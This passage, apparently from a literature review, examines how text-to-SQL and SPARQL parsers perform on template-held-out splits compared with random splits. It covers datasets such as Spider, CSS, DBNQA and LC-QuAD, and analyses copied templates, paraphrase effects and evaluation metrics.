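| Herzig and Berant | GeoQuery, FunQL | Standard sequence-to-sequence | 78.5 | 46.0 | 32.5 |
| Herzig and Berant | GeoQuery, FunQL | BART-base | 87.1 | 67.0 | 20.1 |
| Shaw and colleagues | GeoQuery, FunQL | T5-Base | 91.1 | 87.0 | 4.1 |
| Shaw and colleagues | GeoQuery, FunQL | T5-3B | 93.2 (standard split) | 83.1 | 10.1 |
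| Shaw and colleagues | Spider, SQL | T5-Base | 82.0 | 59.3 | 22.7 |
| Shaw and colleagues | Spider, SQL | T5-3B | 85.6 | 64.8 | 20.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CSS, SQL | RATSQL | 89.0 | 58.9 | 30.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CSS, SQL | LGESQL | 90.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CSS, SQL | PICARD | 70.3 | 49.8 | 20.5 |

The GeoQuery scores from Herzig and Berant's setup measure execution accuracy. The others measure exact match, which ignores the values in queries on Spider and CSS. PICARD's random-split score is odd, because the same system got 93.8% on the development data.

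None of these models comes near zero. Pretraining shouldn't get credit for the whole improvement since 2018, though, because the GeoQuery experiments also changed other things. Shaw and colleagues replaced the names in the questions with placeholders and used FunQL, which writes queries as nested functions such as `longest(river)` and so follows English more closely than SQL does. In SQL, with names masked, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' attention model fell from 73% on the random split to 31% on the template split. A standard sequence-to-sequence model keeps 46% on the template split in FunQL.

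A model can have a small gap between the standard and template splits without T5's pretraining. Syntactic Attention, one of Shaw and colleagues' comparison models, lacks that pretraining but was designed for compositional tasks, and it fell only from 77.5% on the standard split to 70.6% on the template split. CGPS, another specialised design, fell from 62.1% to 32.8%, so a specialised architecture does not ensure a small gap.

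GeoQuery's template split is also a mild test. When Shaw and colleagues chose test questions to make the combinations of atoms as unfamiliar as possible, T5-Base scored 54.3%, even though every atom occurred in training. The 87.0% on new templates is partly due to how similar the withheld templates are to the others. Greater size didn't help there either, as T5-3B, with about 14 times as many parameters as T5-Base, scored four points lower.

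Spider in SQL is the better guide to how people use text-to-SQL, and T5-Base scores 23 points lower on its template split than on its random split. Many of the template split's test questions need a table or column that no training query uses, but T5-Base got only 62% even on the other questions. Access to the schema matters more when the template is new. When Shaw and colleagues ran T5-Base without the list of tables and columns that they normally append to each question, its score fell from 82.0% to 76.5% on the random split and from 59.3% to 45.3% on the template split.

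CSS has a third division, by database, on which RATSQL scores 43.4%. This lower score doesn't by itself show that a new schema is harder than a new template, because the database and template splits use different data. For the database split, Zhang and colleagues added 19 databases, made by merging, splitting and linking tables from the original two, and used 33,620 examples in all. The training set was therefore several times larger, and the same requests probably occur in both the training and test sets with different SQL. RATSQL still did worse, which suggests that small schema changes are a serious obstacle in their own right.

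### New combinations of seen parts

Template splits of Spider and CSS mix new combinations with new atoms. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Compositional Generalization in Context Dependent Text-to-SQL Parsing*, separated the two in a setting where users refine a query over several turns. A user might ask for all flights and then add "only those from Boston". The first request and the modification each have a template. For each test question, both templates appear in training, but never together.

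Seven systems scored between 62% and 76% on questions from the SParC dataset whose combinations of templates occurred in training, and between 17% and 26% on new combinations. The best system on familiar combinations, which uses T5-3B, fell from 75.8% to 22.0%. These losses are larger than any in the table above, although every individual template had appeared in training.

However, the two groups of questions differ in origin. People wrote the familiar questions for the original dataset. For the new ones, a program recombined SQL statements, a fine-tuned T5 model wrote the follow-up questions, and experts removed unrealistic queries and revised the wording. Only 372 of 5,958 candidates remained. Some of these may still have been unusual requests, in which case the drop would overstate the effect of recombination.

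### Results from 2025 and 2026

Few published results test recent language models on template splits, and even fewer cover both the template and random splits of the same SQL dataset. The closest experiments each lack part of this comparison.

Somov and Tutubalina tested recent models on a corrected version of Spider, using a template split that masks table and column names. GPT-4 reached 86% execution accuracy with the five most similar training questions and their queries in the prompt. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B scored 67% and 70%, and two sizes of T5 scored 69% and 74%. They report no random-split results, so the template gap is unknown, but for GPT-4 it is at most 14 points. GPT-4 did worse on new databases (77%) than on new templates in known databases, while Llama 3 did better on new databases.

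*Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports GeoQuery scores on both random and template splits, using gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, now an old model. Instead of fine-tuning the model, they trained a retriever to choose examples for the prompt. With their best retriever, exact match was 78.2% on the random split and 59.6%, 33.8% and 48.5% on three template splits. With randomly chosen examples, it was 11.4% on the random split and 8% to 9% on the template splits.

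For a prompted model, "seen" means that a query with the same template is in the prompt. A good retriever can find one under a random split, and random picks rarely include one. The gap nearly vanished with random examples, which suggests that it came mostly from having the right template to copy. (With scores that low there was not much room for a gap in any case.)

The most informative recent experiment uses a measure of query similarity instead of a template split. In *Know Your Context Bank*, Li, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) studied systems that draw on a bank of approved questions and queries, which companies often keep. They broke each SQL query into separate decisions, such as a filter, a join or an aggregation, and trained a model to estimate the share of decisions two queries have in common. They used this model to produce test questions at chosen distances from a bank of 1,501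 entries. The table gives execution accuracy in percent.

| Model | Reworded bank question | About ¼ of the logic new | About ½ new | About ¾ new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, no examples | 76.8 | 78.0 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, three examples from the bank | 99.0 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on other databases | 54.4 | 39.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the bank | 92.4 | 55.0 | 45.5 | 41.0 |

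Gemini's score falls 20 points between the first column and the last, to about what it gets with no examples. A comparison of only seen and unseen queries would show the large gap but not this return to the no-example score. Gemini loses the help of familiar queries but keeps its own ability to write SQL. The lookup baseline had no such ability, and the networks of 2018 had little. Qwen shows the same pattern at a lower level, dropping from 92.4% to 41.0%, which matches the score of a copy that never trained on the bank.

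The first row is level partly because the researchers selected questions to be equally difficult without examples at every distance. The farthest group has only 100 questions, and Gemini and Claude wrote the questions. The researchers ran each configuration once.

Fine-tuning can also make a model perform worse than it did before. Li, Pourreza and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B on the bank until it reproduced 98% of the reworded questions. Where half the logic was new, it then scored 58%, down from 73% before fine-tuning.

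Vasu and Mangannavar (2026), in *GLARE*, fine-tuned a pretrained model, Gemma 2 9B, on 50,000 questions generated from 24 SQL templates. The questions are about a database that records which objects an image classifier relies on. The model returned the right result for 95.2% of new questions from those templates, but for only 19.5% of 118 questions that need constructs absent from the templates. Two of the ten question types in this second set only extend familiar filters, and they account for 20 of the 23 correct answers. The model failed almost completely on the other eight types and scored 0% on six of them, including questions that need a `CASE` expression or a ranking function.

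`CASE` almost certainly appeared in Gemma 2's pretraining data. Heavy training on 24 templates seems to have kept the model from using what it had learned in pretraining, much as Gemma-4 got worse on half-new questions. The experiment can't confirm this, because the original model rarely produced valid SQL for this prompt, even on the easy questions.

### What stays fixed and what changes

Dividing one dataset both ways removes the differences between databases, topics and annotators from the comparison. It still changes more than the templates.

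Scores on Long and colleagues' three template splits of GeoQuery differ by up to 26 points with the same model and retrieval method, so a result from a single split depends heavily on which templates are held out. The number of questions in a test set also overstates its effective size, because questions from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. The CSS template test set has about 430 questions but only 43 templates. If a model got either all or none of each template's questions right, the standard error would be about 7.5 points. That is small compared with a 30-point drop, but too large to rank RATSQL and LGESQL reliably.

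Withholding a template also removes all its phrasings from training, so the test questions are worded less familiarly as well as needing new SQL. Vasu and Mangannavar tested phrasing separately, with 182 questions that need only the 24 trained templates but are phrased in unfamiliar ways. Gemma 2's score fell from 95.2% to 45.1%. Many of those phrasings were deliberately awkward, such as double negations and slang, but the change of wording alone still lowered the score more than most of the template splits in this section did.

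Spider has been public since 2018, so GPT-4 may have been trained on its queries before Somov and Tutubalina withheld any. If so, the 86% partly measures memorisation.

The two divisions test a model on different questions, and the withheld templates may simply be harder. A stricter design would keep the same test questions and train two models, one with other instances of their templates and one without. Li, Pourreza and colleagues came close to this with two versions of Qwen, which they trained with the same recipe on sets of equal size and scored on the same questions. The version trained on the bank scored 38 points higher on reworded questions, 15.5 points higher when a quarter of the logic was new, and 1 point higher when three quarters was new.

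## Knowledge-graph question datasets divided both ways

Question datasets for knowledge graphs reuse templates even more than text-to-SQL datasets do, because programs generate most of the large ones. The program usually fills a few dozen hand-made templates with names from the graph, and paid workers then reword the questions. Hand-written collections have stayed small. Those in the long-running series that Linjordet and Balog describe have roughly 50 to 500 questions each.

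Diallo, Reyd and Zouaq (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Neural SPARQL Query Generation from Natural Language Questions*, counted the templates in three of these datasets. A template is a question pattern paired with its query pattern. Sennrich and Ahmadi (2025), in *Conversational Lexicography*, generated the fourth dataset, which contains questions about words, such as "What is the gender of Apfel in German?" The knowledge graphs are DBpedia, which comes from Wikipedia, and Wikidata, which volunteers edit.

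| Dataset | Graph | Instances | Templates | Average instances per template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD 1.0 | DBpedia | 5,000 | 35 | 143 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Wikidata | 30,225 | 34 | 889 |
| DBNQA (the part with identifiable templates) | DBpedia | 382,794 | 512 | 748 |
| Sennrich and Ahmadi's dataset | Wikidata | 1.2 million | 189 | 6,191 |

With this many instances per template, a random split almost never leaves a template out of the training set. *FRASE* (Diallo and Zouaq, 2025) confirmed this for the original split of LC-QuAD 2.0, where every template occurs in the training, validation and test sets.

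They count 30 templates in that dataset, not 34, and Linjordet and Balog mention 22 hand-made ones, so the masking rule matters here too. It matters most for DBNQA, where the 512 templates in the table share only 157 query patterns. A split can therefore withhold a template while the same SPARQL pattern stays in training with a different question.

### From seed to instance in DBNQA

DBNQA's creators began with "seeds", which are questions and queries from LC-QuAD 1.0 and a smaller hand-written set. One seed asks "Is Peter Piper Pizza in the pizza industry?" Its query, with identifiers shortened, is:

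```
ASK WHERE { :Peter_Piper_Pizza :industry :Pizza }
```

`ASK` makes this a yes/no query. The creators replaced the two names in both the question and the query with slots, giving the template "Is B in the A industry?" For the LC-QuAD seeds, a script made most of these replacements and SPARQL experts reviewed the output. The creators then searched DBpedia with the template for every pair of entities that fits it. Each pair gives an instance, such as "Is robot comics in the publishing industry?" or "Is tiger aircraft in the aerospace industry?"

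The slots in DBNQA's templates replace entities but not relations, so `:industry` stays in the template and each template covers only questions that use the same relations. LC-QuAD's 5,000 questions come from only 38 graph shapes, an average of about 130 seeds per shape, so withholding a fifth of the seeds almost certainly leaves nearly every shape in training. An unseen template in DBNQA is therefore usually a familiar shape with an unfamiliar relation, combination of relations or wording. If relations were masked too, the split would hardly count as template-held-out.

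Linjordet and Balog could not simply sort the instances by template, because DBNQA doesn't record which template produced which instance. They worked forwards from LC-QuAD's standard division, which puts 80% of the seeds in training and 20% in the test set:

1. A template goes to the test side if its question is identical to a test seed's question, except that each slot may stand for an unbroken run of words. The relations in the two queries must also be the same.
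2. An instance goes to the test side if its question matches a test template in the same way, and its query contains the template's relations in the same order.
3. Everything else stays on the training side, and a random tenth of it becomes the validation set.

After removing duplicates, Linjordet and Balog had 659,313 training, 73,257 validation and 148,397 test instances. The validation questions share templates with the training data and the test questions do not, so one trained model can be scored on both seen and unseen templates. They call their matching of questions to templates a best effort. Any instance of a test template that the rules missed would have stayed in training and made the test easier.

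### Three experiments on DBNQA

The models are three small recurrent networks, each with two layers of 128 units. One has no attention, one attends to the whole question at each step, and one attends to a small window of it. Linjordet and Balog took them from *Neural Machine Translating from Natural Language to SPARQL*, which reports BLEU scores of up to 98 and accuracy of up to 94% for the best of its eight models. That paper split DBNQA at random.

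Linjordet and Balog measured BLEU and perplexity. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives to each correct token, so lower is better and 1 is perfect:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(Q_t \mid q, Q_{<t})\right)$$

The first experiment compared the two ways of dividing the data.

| Network | BLEU, random split | BLEU, seen templates | BLEU, unseen templates | Perplexity, seen | Perplexity, unseen |
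|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 62.5 | 65.0 | 41.1 | 2.3 | 11.9 |
| Global attention | 79.2 | 85.1 | 54.4 | 1.6 | 7.7 |
| Local attention | 80.5 | 84.7 | 54.6 | 1.6 | 9.0 |

The network with local attention loses 30 BLEU points on unseen templates. On seen templates, the same network does slightly better than its counterpart does on the random split, so weaker training doesn't explain the drop.

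The change in perplexity is more striking. On average, the network gives the correct next token a probability of about 62% on seen templates and 11% on unseen ones. An average that low can come from a few confident mistakes. If four fifths of the tokens had a probability of 90%, the others would need to average about 1 in 40,000 to produce a perplexity of 9. A network that recognises the start of a query and then continues with the wrong training template would produce this pattern, although the averages alone aren't enough to confirm that this happened.

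The second experiment compared training on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training set. Both attention networks improved steadily with more data, on unseen templates as well as seen ones. Linjordet and Balog describe the gains as small but consistent. The network without attention improved in perplexity, but its BLEU score fell slightly.

This seems to conflict with the idea that more instances of the same templates add no new structure, but more accurate entity names could explain it. The smallest sample has about 82,000 instances, so it probably already covers most of the templates. Larger samples contain more entities, and these networks have to learn how each entity appears in a query because they can't copy names from the question. Getting more names right would raise BLEU on unseen templates even if the networks learned nothing more about building queries.

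For the third experiment, Linjordet and Balog moved half of the test seeds into training, which raised the training share from 80% to 90%. BLEU on unseen templates rose from 54.6 to 56.9 with local attention and from 41.1 to 42.6 without attention, but fell from 54.4 to 53.1 with global attention. These changes are about as large as the variation between random splits. Perplexity improved for all three networks, most with local attention, from 9.0 to 6.6. The comparison isn't exact, since moving the seeds also removed half of the test templates. The results suggest that more templates may help, but the test was weak because it added only an eighth more seeds to training.

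Linjordet and Balog conclude that memorised templates explain much of the performance on random splits, and that some generalisation to new templates does occur.

### What a BLEU score of 55 can mean

A score of 54.6 is hard to interpret as a measure of generalisation, because all SPARQL queries share keywords, brackets and variables. Linjordet and Balog did not measure how many queries were correct. In other results, scores in this range accompany very different levels of accuracy.

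Sennrich and Ahmadi used their 189 templates to train GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch and to fine-tune Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion). They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model, with example questions and queries in its prompt. The first test used new instances of the training templates. For the second, they changed the questions so that each needed a different type of query. For example, "What is the gender of Apfel in German?" became "Is the gender of Apfel in German feminine?", which requires `ASK` instead of `SELECT`. They counted a query as correct if its results included the expected answer.

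| Model | Correct, familiar queries | Correct, altered queries | BLEU, familiar | BLEU, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained from scratch | 90% | 0% | 94.4 | 0.3 |
| Phi-1.5, fine-tuned | 86% | 0% | 92.1 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with examples | 87% | 41% | 99.2 | 72.7 |

Phi-1.5 got none of the altered queries right, and its BLEU score on them was almost the same as that of Linjordet and Balog's best network on unseen templates. Sennrich and Ahmadi found that the model put words from the question in suitable places but kept close to the query structures in its training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes adapted an example by nesting a `SELECT` query inside an `ASK` query.

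The altered queries aren't a strict template-held-out test, since some of the 189 templates also produce `ASK` queries. Two of the three models scored zero on the altered queries even though their training data included `ASK`. GPT-2 was one of them, yet it had the highest accuracy of the three on familiar queries, so a developer who tested only familiar queries would have chosen it.

A model with a BLEU score in the fifties may get many queries right or almost none. Diallo and colleagues trained a Transformer without pretraining on their part of DBNQA, divided so that training templates recur in the test set. It scored 58 BLEU, and 47% of its queries returned the right answer. The same architecture scored 57 on LC-QuAD 2.0, where only 0.8% of its answers were right. The BLEU score of 54.6 on DBNQA's unseen templates therefore shows partial transfer, but the share of correct queries could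 be anywhere from zero to a substantial minority.

### New wording for a known query

Withholding a question pattern together with its query pattern tests both paraphrase and composition. Diallo and colleagues measured the effect of paraphrase separately. LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 contain two versions of each question, one close to the template and one that a person reworded. For example, "how many movies are there whose director is Stanley Kubrick?" becomes "how many movies did Stanley Kubrick direct?"

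They tested T5-small, a pretrained model, and ConvSeq2Seq, a non-pretrained convolutional network that can copy from its input. They appended the identifiers each query needs to its question, in random order, so that the models didn't have to recall them. The table gives execution accuracy in percent, excluding questions whose reference query returns nothing.

| Model | Dataset | Template wording in training and test | Trained on template wording, tested on reworded test questions | Trained on template wording, tested on reworded training questions | Reworded questions in training and test |
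|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | LC-QuAD 1.0 | 96 | 34 | 34 | 72 |
| T5-small | LC-QuAD 2.0 | 90 | 32 | 24 | 76 |
| ConvSeq2Seq | LC-QuAD 1.0 | 77 | 23 | 32 | 52 |
| ConvSeq2Seq | LC-QuAD 2.0 | 66 | 11 | 15 | 25 |

T5-small failed on two thirds to three quarters of the reworded training questions, even though it had trained on the exact queries it needed and had the right identifiers in the input. It had learned to connect each query with a fixed wording. Training on reworded questions restored much of its accuracy, so the failure was partly due to the uniform wording of the training data.

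These losses of about 60 points occur without any new query template, and they are larger than most of the template gaps for SQL. A low score on a SPARQL split that withholds question and query patterns together may therefore reflect difficulty with paraphrase more than difficulty with composing queries.

Diallo and colleagues also found a clear case of template lookup on the standard split of LC-QuAD 2.0. In one setting, their copying models read the question with all names and relations hidden. "What is the country for head of state of mahmoud abbas" and "what is the medication for significant drug interaction of erythromycin" then look identical, but the unknown item is the subject of the triple in the first query and the object in the second. The first pattern occurs 1,431 times in training and the second 1,344 times. The models always wrote the more frequent pattern, so they got every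 question of the other kind wrong. All the copying models levelled off at around 70% accuracy in this setting.

### Six withheld templates in LC-QuAD 2.0

Reyd and Zouaq (2023), in *Assessing the Generalization Capabilities of Neural Machine Translation Models*, established the template-held-out split that later work on LC-QuAD 2.0 uses. Following Reyd and Zouaq, *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval* (2025) splits 30,000 questions by identifier. Every test query contains at least one identifier absent from training, but its template may be familiar, so this split tests generalisation to new names rather than to new structure.

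Diallo and Zouaq evaluated recent language models on the template version. They grouped the 30,225 questions by template, trained on 24 of the 30 templates and tested on 3,024 questions from the other six. Their main model is Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and did best of five models on the original split. F1 gives partial credit when a query returns only some of the right answers or adds wrong ones.

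| Phi-4, questions with template wording | BLEU | Execution accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original split, all templates seen | 86 | 37 | 46 |
| Template-held-out split | 73 | 41 | 50 |
| Template-held-out split, with semantic frames | 81 | 52 | 65 |

Withholding the templates lowers BLEU by 13 points but raises execution accuracy by four, with both metrics computed on the same outputs.

Diallo and Zouaq explain this by length. The withheld templates have much longer queries than the training data (which makes length a confound in this split), and Phi-4 tends to write short ones. The brevity penalty then lowers BLEU, but a short query has fewer places for an error and can still return the right answer. Their example question "What is the Chinese dynasty that replaced the Yuan dynasty?" can illustrate how. Suppose that the reference query is

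```
SELECT ?x WHERE { ?x :replaces :Yuan . ?x :instance_of :dynasty }
```

and the model writes

```
SELECT ?x WHERE { ?x :replaces :Yuan }
```

If everything that replaced the Yuan dynasty is itself a dynasty, the missing condition does not change the answer. The reference has twelve tokens and the output eight. All 8 of the output's tokens appear in the reference, as do 6 of its 7 pairs, 5 of its 6 triples and 4 of its 5 runs of four, for a geometric mean of 0.87. The brevity penalty is $e^{1-12/8} = 0.61$, so the BLEU score is 53. This correct query scores 21 points lower than the wrong query about orders in 2023, which scored 74.

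Wrong identifiers are probably another reason for the small change in accuracy. On the original split, Phi-4's queries overlap heavily with the references but only 37% return the right answer, which suggests that the structure is often right and the errors are most likely in the identifiers. Wikidata uses codes such as P1365 for "replaces", and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong while barely changing BLEU. In Diallo and colleagues' experiments, T5-small got 13% of the answers right on LC-QuAD 2.0 without the identifiers and 90% with them. When most failures come from identifiers, execution accuracy can't show much of the damage from new templates.

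The four-point rise could also easily be due to chance, because the 3,024 test questions come from only six templates. If the templates are equally common and, as assumed for CSS, a model gets either all or none of a template's questions right, the standard error would be about 20 points. The result doesn't show that unseen templates are easier, or even equally hard.

Empty results can also inflate execution accuracy. Diallo and colleagues removed every question whose reference query returns nothing. These questions made up 4% of the LC-QuAD 2.0 test set and almost 20% of DBNQA's.

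### What semantic frames add

Diallo and Zouaq mainly wanted to test whether describing a question's meaning helps with new templates. They took these descriptions from FrameNet, a database of typical situations, called frames, and the roles in each. The question about the Yuan dynasty fits a frame named Replacing, which has roles for the old and the new item. "Yuan dynasty" fills the role of the old item. The role of the new item stays empty, and an empty role often corresponds to the variable that the query should return. The researchers expected frames to help because different wordings of the question should lead to the same frame.

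Adding frames to the questions in both the training and test sets raised accuracy on the six withheld templates from 41% to 52%, and BLEU from 73 to 81, close to its level on seen templates. This comparison is more reliable than the one between splits because the test questions are the same.

However, the frames contain information that a deployed system wouldn't have. To choose them, Diallo and Zouaq took the relations and classes from the correct query for each question, looked up their descriptions in Wikidata, and retrieved the frame with the most similar description. Giving Phi-4 the frame Replacing thus reveals that the correct query contains a relation like "replaces". The 11-point gain shows what frames could contribute if a system detected them almost perfectly from the question. It also suggests that much of the difficulty on these templates was in choosing the relation. Diallo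 and Zouaq do not report how frames affect results for the template wording on the original split, so it's unclear whether frames help more with unseen templates than with seen ones.

They then trained models on template wording and tested them on reworded questions. All five did worse than on template wording.

| Model | Accuracy, template wording | Accuracy, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 37 | 21 |
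| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 37B | 30 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23 | 13 |
| Mistral 7B GritLM | 20 | 15 |

Another table in the same work gives 14% instead of 21% for Phi-4. Rewording clearly lowered Phi-4's accuracy, but the six unseen templates did not. Training on both wordings brought accuracy on reworded questions to 30%, and adding frames brought it to 38%. Frames had to be present in both training and test, since accuracy was 15% with frames in training only. In a later published version, Diallo and Zouaq (2026) extend the method to LC-QuAD 1.0 and QALD-10 and report consistent gains there too.

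### Separating new combinations from new relations

A withheld template in DBNQA can be difficult because it combines relations in a new way or because it uses a relation that never occurred in training. The overall BLEU score doesn't separate these causes. GrailQA does, because Gu and colleagues test the two cases at separate levels, compositional and zero-shot. A model that does well at the compositional level but badly at the zero-shot level needs a better way to find relations in the graph. The opposite result would suggest that the model has trouble combining known parts.

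Researchers can apply the levels to an existing dataset by comparing the schema items in each test query with those in training, then moving questions until every level has enough. For DBNQA, the comparison would show how many of the 148,397 test questions contain a relation absent from the training queries.

Fewer datasets of this kind exist for property graphs, in which both nodes and links can carry attributes. People commonly query these graphs in the Cypher language. Many existing datasets contain only fairly simple queries, but at least one newer benchmark has manually annotated Cypher queries and separate i.i.d., compositional and length partitions. The separate length partition is useful because LC-QuAD 2.0's template-held-out split combines longer queries with new templates.

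## What models write when the template is new

A model that scores near zero on unseen templates may be repeating queries from its training data regardless of the question, or it may be building new queries and getting part of each one wrong. Exact match gives both failures the same score, so several groups have sorted the wrong outputs to distinguish them.

### Copied templates and new ones

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues sorted the outputs of their copying model, whose accuracy fell from 70% to almost nothing on Advising. Each output was fully correct, correct except for names or values, a copy of another query's template, or a match for no known template.

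| Dataset, query split | Outputs | Correct | Only names or values wrong | Another query's template | No known template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 705 | 5 | 0 | 675 | 25 |
| Scholar | 315 | 17 | 0 | 94 | 204 |
| ATIS | 347 | 111 | 6 | 68 | 162 |

On Advising, 96% of the outputs reproduce a template from a different question. The network behaves almost exactly like the template lookup baseline here, even though it can in principle compose queries.

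On ATIS, by contrast, 279 of the 347 outputs (80%) match no training template. Of these, 117 have the right template, which is always unseen on a query split, though six of them contain a wrong name. The other 162 have a wrong template. On Scholar, 70% of the outputs are new but only 17 are right. Scores are low on both Advising (1%) and Scholar (5%), but the model mostly copies training templates on Advising and mostly produces new ones on Scholar.

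The last category includes both outputs that recombine pieces of training queries, as the task requires, and simple slips, such as an extra comma in the `WHERE` clause. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues don't report how many of each there are, so the 204 new queries on Scholar are an upper limit on the number of failed attempts at composition.

A model has to write new templates to succeed on a template-held-out split, but the new templates it writes are often wrong. Oren and colleagues sorted the errors of their models on four SQL datasets. For their baseline, 76% of the errors used a training template, 20% used a new one and 5% were invalid SQL. They then replaced the part of the model that writes the query with one that picks rules from an SQL grammar. Copied templates fell to 26% of the errors and new ones rose to 70%, but exact match rose only from 10.8% to 14.1%, so the change mostly replaced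 one kind of wrong query with another. Another of their models reached 24.1%, although 41% of its errors were still copies.

Larger models do not necessarily copy training queries less often. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models with 60 million to 62 billion parameters and counted how often they reproduced a training query on GeoQuery splits where no test query occurs in training. Larger fine-tuned models did so more often. This trend did not appear with prompt tuning, which trains a few added parameters and leaves the model unchanged, or when the model only received examples in its prompt.

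One example comes from a dataset of calendar requests. Given "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", the smallest T5 model correctly turned "with my team" into a list of attendees. The largest, with 11 billion parameters, made "Team Meeting" the title of the event, fitting the new information into a pattern it knew. Fine-tuning seems at least partly responsible for copying, which is consistent with the damage that heavy training on a few templates did to Gemma models.

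When a model copies a template from training, the resulting query usually runs without error. In Vasu and Mangannavar's test of SQL constructs absent from training, 99% of Gemma 2's queries ran, but 19.5% returned the right result. They describe this as graceful degradation, because the model falls back on the closest known template instead of writing invalid SQL. For a user who can't read SQL, a wrong result is arguably worse than an error message, because it looks normal but answers a different question.

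### Twenty choices at 90%

A low exact match can also hide a lot of ability. Suppose that a query requires 20 independent choices, such as which function, column or condition to write, and that a model makes each one correctly with probability 0.9. It gets 18 of the 20 right on average, but the share of fully correct queries is only

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If a query takes 20 independent choices and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, about 1% of its queries will be entirely correct. At 95% per choice the share is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. A model with an exact match of 1% may therefore be much closer to useful than you would guess from its score.

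If a model always picks the closest known template, and that template differs from the reference in two of the 20 choices, the model also gets 90% of the choices right. Its token overlap may be high, but its exact match on unseen templates is zero, and better template selection can't change that. An average of 90% per choice is compatible with any exact match between 0% and 90%. Exact match is 0% if every query contains two errors and 90% if all the errors fall in a tenth of the queries. The figure of 12% assumes that the choices are independent, which isn't true of real models because each token depends on the ones before it.

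The output categories help to separate these cases. Independent slips would mostly produce new, slightly broken queries and would hardly ever exactly reproduce another known template. On Advising, this happened 675 times out of 705, so near misses can't explain that result. They remain possible on ATIS and Scholar.

Oren and colleagues read 30 outputs that exact match had marked wrong, all from a model with pretrained word representations on the template-held-out split. Four were equivalent to the reference. Seven had a similar meaning, for example flights that leave *at* a certain time instead of *after* it. Another four diverged slightly and 15 diverged a lot. About a third of the outputs were therefore right or nearly right in meaning, although a sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate.

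A similar pattern appears in the related task of turning formal objects into English. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, trained a small network to explain certificates, which are machine-checkable records that a workflow does or does not have some property. An explanation counts as sound only if it leads to no wrong facts. With a single decoding method, the explanations preserved 94% of the certificates' facts on average, but only 61.7% were sound. The first figure depends on missing facts and the second on wrong ones. A better method, which chose among many candidate explanations, left 42 failures out of 420, and 33 of those had exactly one wrong fact.

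Partial credit is therefore most informative on unseen templates, but researchers don't always report it there. Pfeifer and colleagues define an F1 score for their whole test set, while their separate score for withheld templates requires the complete answer to match. Token overlap is a poor substitute because a query copied from a similar template can also score well. On LC-QuAD 2.0, token overlap even moved in the opposite direction from execution accuracy.

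### Which unseen templates succeed

Some unseen templates are reliably easier than others. In *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) fine-tuned four pretrained models, two sizes each of T5 and BART, on many splits whose training and test sets shared no queries. On 75% to 87% of the test questions, depending on the dataset, all four models succeeded or all four failed. If models with the same accuracies had failed at random, they would have agreed on 16% to 57%. Difficulty depends mostly on the query and the training data, at least among models this similar.

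Bogin and colleagues propose that a query is hard if it contains a small piece unlike anything in training. They turn this into a score in four steps:

1. Parse the query into a tree, with each function above its arguments, and link neighbouring arguments to each other.
2. List the connected pieces of two, three or four symbols. They call these local structures.
3. Compare each piece with the pieces in the training queries. Identical pieces have a similarity of 1. If two pieces differ in one symbol, their similarity depends on how far the two symbols share the same neighbours in training. All other pairs of pieces have a similarity of 0.
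4. Give the query the score of its least familiar piece.

In symbols, the easiness of a query $Q$ is

$$\hat{e}(Q) = \min_{s \in Q}\; \max_{s' \in \text{training}} \mathrm{sim}(s, s')$$

In the Orders dataset, for example, the withheld query, written as functions, is `count(filter(year, NUMBER))`. The training queries are `count(filter(customer_id, NUMBER))` and `max(amount, filter(year, NUMBER))`. Every linked pair of symbols in the withheld query also occurs in training. The chain count–filter–year is new, but training includes count–filter–customer_id, and `year` and `customer_id` have the same neighbours. The withheld query therefore scores 1, meaning easy. The query for a year's smallest order scores 0, because `min` has no neighbours in training to compare.

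The first of these predictions may well be wrong. The Orders split is hard because "how many" always appears with a customer in the training questions, and the score does not account for the questions. Bogin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

They tested how well the score separates questions that most of the models solved from those that most failed, using four datasets, one of them in two versions. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen solved question scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, which is 50% for guessing.

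| Dataset | Local structures, best size | Pairs of adjacent tokens | Query length |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVR, generated questions | 93.3 | 88.5 | 49.7 |
| Overnight, generated questions | 91.0 | 58.2 | 45.9 |
| Overnight, reworded by people | 78.4 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| Schema2QA, generated questions | 81.6 | 69.7 | 43.4 |
| ATIS, questions from people | 81.4 | 69.9 | 47.4 |

Local structures predict success well on every dataset, though less well on those with questions written by people. The first column slightly overstates how well they predict it, because it uses the best of three piece sizes for each dataset. On the reworded version of Overnight, for example, pieces of two symbols reach only 67.9.

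Query length predicts nothing here, although Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suggested that longer queries might have a better chance of being correct. They based this on ATIS and Advising, where the reference queries were about 30% longer when their model wrote something new than when it copied. Their own results for Scholar were already evidence against this idea.

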